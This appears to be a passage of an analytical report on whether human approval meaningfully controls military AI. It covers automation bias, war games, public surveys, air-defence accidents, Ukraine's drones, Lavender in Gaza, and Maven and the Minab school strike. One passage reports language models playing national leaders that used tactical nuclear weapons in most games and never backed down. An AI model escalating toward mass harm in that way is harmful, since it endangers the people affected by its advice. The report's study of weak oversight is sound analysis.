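Prompting people to reason for themselves can also reduce overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it did, although the task was planning healthy meals, and suggest that a targeting system could make operators deliberate before it displays its advice. This would suit a planned strike on a building much better than the defence of a ship. Explanations are less dependable, since Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can make misplaced trust more likely. None of these experiments tested whether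 fewer alerts would help.

More accurate software can make human supervision less effective. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Very accurate software may still lead to fewer mistakes overall, but a supervisor is then a weak safeguard against those that remain.

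DARPA has tested how many machines one person can supervise. In the last field exercise of its OFFSET programme, in 2021, a single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots through missions in a mock town. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

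So one person can direct a large swarm, at least if, like this commander, they belong to the team that developed it. But the commander gave orders to groups of robots rather than approving what each drone did. The researchers measured workload, not whether the commander would have noticed one drone picking the wrong target.

### Escalation in war games

Researchers use war games to study whether fast machines would make a crisis worse or even start a flash war. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a game about a crisis in East Asia in which the forces relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines may be worse than people at understanding the signals that countries send to calm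 a crisis.

This was one game, so we can't infer from it how often such an accident would happen. People also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave in this type of game, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. The game is useful mainly as a worked example of how the accident could happen.

Language models can play many more games than people can. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give way, even when losing.

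There are good reasons not to read that 95 per cent as a forecast. The models' choices had no real consequences, and no advisers, allies or generals could argue against them. Payne had the models play heads of state, a role no government proposes to give them, and developers have since replaced all three with newer models. A ship's missile defences also run on a different kind of software from language models.

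In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional US-China crisis to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers told them to represent pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious defect in a tool for predicting what people would do, and it would also give a commander reason to worry about using such a model for advice.

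### What the public accepts

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries early in 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so 4 is the midpoint. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

| Use of AI | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
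| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

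In every country, support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and lowest for the system that destroys enemy units by itself. But Britain was the only country where average support for that system fell below the midpoint.

The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was 6.05 out of 7 among Americans and 6.17 among Germans. Many respondents evidently hold the principle but will tolerate an exception. The question's wording may have encouraged this, because it described a "defence system" that attacks enemy units on a battlefield. The researchers expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. Many people also had no view, and about a third of the French sample did not rate the autonomous system.

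None of the six questions involves an enemy that has already handed such decisions to machines, which is the situation advocates of speed have in mind. There is a hint that this would affect people's answers. Respondents who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, and Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because rivals will have it. Their survey can't distinguish this from other explanations.

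Horowitz ran survey experiments on Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Surveys that don't mention rivals may therefore overstate how firmly the public would oppose these weapons in a war. But reading that rivals are developing a weapon is still a milder prompt than an enemy using one.

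## What weapons in use show

Armed forces have let machines fire at incoming missiles for more than forty years, and the accidents are fairly well documented. Newer systems in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran handle far more targets, and a person still formally approves each strike in most of them.

### Air and missile defence

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American and allied warships carry as a last defence. In automatic mode it fires at any object approaching at a speed within a set range and on a course that could hit the ship, without checking whether the object is friendly. Its main limits are the speed settings, a reach of a mile or two, and the crew's decision about when to switch it on. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers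 that distance in roughly five seconds.

A weapon's short range doesn't prevent every accident. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American attack plane that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Aegis, the combat system on larger American warships, launches missiles that fly much further, so it needs tighter rules. The crew programs it with criteria such as speed, height and direction, and decides how the system may respond to an object that meets them. Aegis can wait for approval or, in its most automatic setting, launch by itself. A switch in the control room can block all launches.

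Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, can also fire automatically within the area it defends. Crews have mainly used that mode against ballistic missiles, which are faster than aircraft and follow a different path, while personally approving shots at aircraft. An operator can halt an automatic engagement if there is time to notice that it is wrong.

These limits failed twice in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. A British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. With about a minute to decide, the crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer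 ordered the launchers to be ready, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Having a human in the loop did not save the Tornado, because the crew had little independent information with which to challenge the computer.

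On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis computer system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but sailors who were also fighting Iranian gunboats reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The captain had a few minutes to decide. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. In a similar case in January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

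People also decided to fire in the best-documented recent case of friendly fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aviators survived. Navy investigators faulted the captain's decision, the crew's training and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American drone in the same region, and both missed. In March 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks. It is unclear what part automation played in that case.

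These accidents are too few and too different to show whether people or machines make more mistakes, but they undermine the idea that human approval is a safeguard by itself. A crew also needs enough time and a second source of information, and in air defence it often has neither.

Targets are also unusually easy to identify in the sky and on the open sea. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, argues that autonomous weapons may work there but cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. His own example is a mistake made by people. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. That supports using software as an adviser, but his stronger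 claim, that AI has a permanent limit in close combat, is much harder to establish.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that newer AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote, so their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. Forty years of experience with Phalanx in air defence is therefore weak evidence about how well a learned system would pick out fighters on a crowded city street.

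### Ukraine

Ukraine has put autonomy into its attack drones mainly because of jamming. A pilot normally steers by live video, but the radio link often breaks near the target, where jammers are strong and the drone is flying low. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen before the link breaks, and software follows the target's image from frame to frame over the last few hundred metres.

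Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from the experience of Ukrainian users and developers, not a controlled trial, so differences in targets or jamming could explain part of the gain. Even so, the improvement is large, and a human can still choose the target.

Software that finds targets by itself has done less well. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data in which human analysts correctly identified 84 per cent of objects, while Maven identified about 60 per cent overall and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those data became public in 2024, so they may understate what current software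 can do.

Russia's Lancet attack drones can select targets from preset categories, according to an article on Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The article also quotes a Ukrainian deputy defence minister as saying that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although Ukraine had "partially implemented" autonomy "in some devices".

Ukraine also wants autonomy because it is short of soldiers and its drone operators are in great danger. The Cipher Brief's analysis *Human vs. Machine* reports that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. In the near term, Ukraine aims to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them while keeping a human in the loop. But the defence minister's ultimate goal is full autonomy.

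The Octopus interceptor drone already operates without a person approving each shot. It detects and destroys incoming Russian drones under rules that people set beforehand, much like the supervised defences that American policy exempts from senior review. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevented.

That is plausible, though mainly because Shaheds come in such large numbers. Each one is slow enough for an operator to judge. Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights since 2022, so a repeat of the *Vincennes* disaster is much less likely. The remaining risk is mostly to Ukraine's own aircraft and drones.

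Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, analyses video from drones and cameras and can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide which to attack. Spending five minutes on each of 12,000 assets would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks. Ukraine is short of people, but this is a small team for an army. Many of the flagged assets may also be duplicates or not worth attacking.

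The Cipher Brief suggests limiting how many priority alerts one person receives and auditing how often reviewers reject the software's proposals. If reviewers approve nearly everything under a heavy workload, commanders should treat that as a warning sign. A high approval rate could also mean that the software is very accurate, so auditors would need to check a sample of approved targets to tell the difference.

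### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used software to help select buildings and people as targets. Gospel, also called Habsora, recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of junior operatives. It recommended more sites than human analysts could, according to investigative reporting cited in cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. Lavender's database at one point marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

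The best-known account comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications that interviewed six intelligence officers in 2024. In Vision of Humanity's retelling, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and said he had "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The original article also reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Just Security, operators reportedly often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

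The Israeli military denied this in a 2024 statement to the Guardian, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

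The two accounts could be partly compatible, since officers may have been required to make an independent check without making a serious one. Testimony from six anonymous officers cannot show how common 20-second reviews were across the army, but it is specific, and the military's general statement does not refute it.

The officers told +972 that the army often attacked suspected militants at home, and that another program alerted it when they arrived. If they are right, the enemy did not force the army to limit each review to 20 seconds. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or a little over nine weeks for 50 analysts working 40 hours a week. A large army could have managed that, though it would have slowed the bombing and some targets might have escaped.

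### Maven and the first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The US military's Maven system suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Maven also helped choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

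The time available to review each target depends on how many people a military assigns to the work and how many targets it chooses to strike. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes, and a hundred would have almost two and a half hours. Real reviews are more complicated, because one target may need an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander in turn.

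The review can also happen before the day of the strike. The Post reported that American planners had spent decades preparing targets for a possible war with Iran, and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. The United States and Israel chose when to attack. A few targets were available only briefly, such as a leader at a known meeting place, but most buildings would still have been there the next day.

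Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that the faster pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back. That is a good reason to have many targets ready to hit at once, but commanders could prepare them by starting the review earlier or hiring more reviewers.

In an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a workload that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 soldiers shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A Vision of Humanity article suggests that Cooper confirmed the goal had been reached, but his remarks were about software that processes information in seconds, not about how long people take to approve a strike.

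Speed did not bring a quick victory. American forces had struck 13,000 targets after about a month, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". We can't know from this war how a slower campaign would have gone, but it gives little support to the idea that the side with the fastest targeting wins.

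### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182, and most of the dead were children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. A UN fact-finding mission also opened an inquiry in March (Reuters, 2026).

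The preliminary American findings were that the United States was responsible and had made a targeting mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base, but satellite images showed that a fence separated the two by 2016. The images also showed play areas and separate entrances.

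In July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper about press reports that an analyst had recorded the site's apparent change to a school as early as 2019. According to the letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the analyst's remark went into a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Later reviews of the site did not correct the database either.

Sources in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to provide targets for the start of the war. If this is right, people overrode a correct computer warning, which is the reverse of the automation bias seen in experiments.

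The role of AI is disputed. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blames human analysts, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base would have been chosen as a target long in advance, and that people would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. But O'Connor, writing in November, cites later media reports in which officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI".

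The best-supported explanation for the strike on the school is old data and a failure to check it. Maven may have contributed, for example by helping planners process more targets than analysts could verify, but no public evidence shows that it selected the school. Reaction time was not the problem, because the site had been a school for years, the planning took weeks, and a person could have removed the building from the target list at any point.

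The military was also slow to learn from the strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site. Yet Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Another official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

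Congress took up the wider problem on 16 September. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that one design flaw can cause many errors because software does so much of the work of combining that intelligence.

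### Errors without a denominator

Even well-studied accidents are hard to turn into error rates. In 2003, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of those engagements were mistakes. But the Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave some 60 Patriot units possibly millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. This suggests that serious mistakes were very rare. The share of engagements that were mistakes is the relevant figure for judging how often a launch is justified, but a pilot who wants to know the risk of flying past a battery needs the rate per encounter.

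For the newer systems, the public often lacks both numbers. Minab is one known error among 13,000 targets, but nobody outside the military can tell how many other strikes hit the wrong place. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran by April, but did not separate civilians killed in strikes on mistaken targets from those killed near real ones. Ukraine's government attributes 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones, but it is fighting the war and has an interest in advertising the weapons.

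Armed forces keep much of the relevant data secret, and they may not always collect it. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was impossible to tell whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. The record-keeping rules in the Senate committee's draft cover autonomous systems, but investigators would need similar records from decision-support software such as Maven to find out whether it makes mistakes like the one at Minab more or less common.
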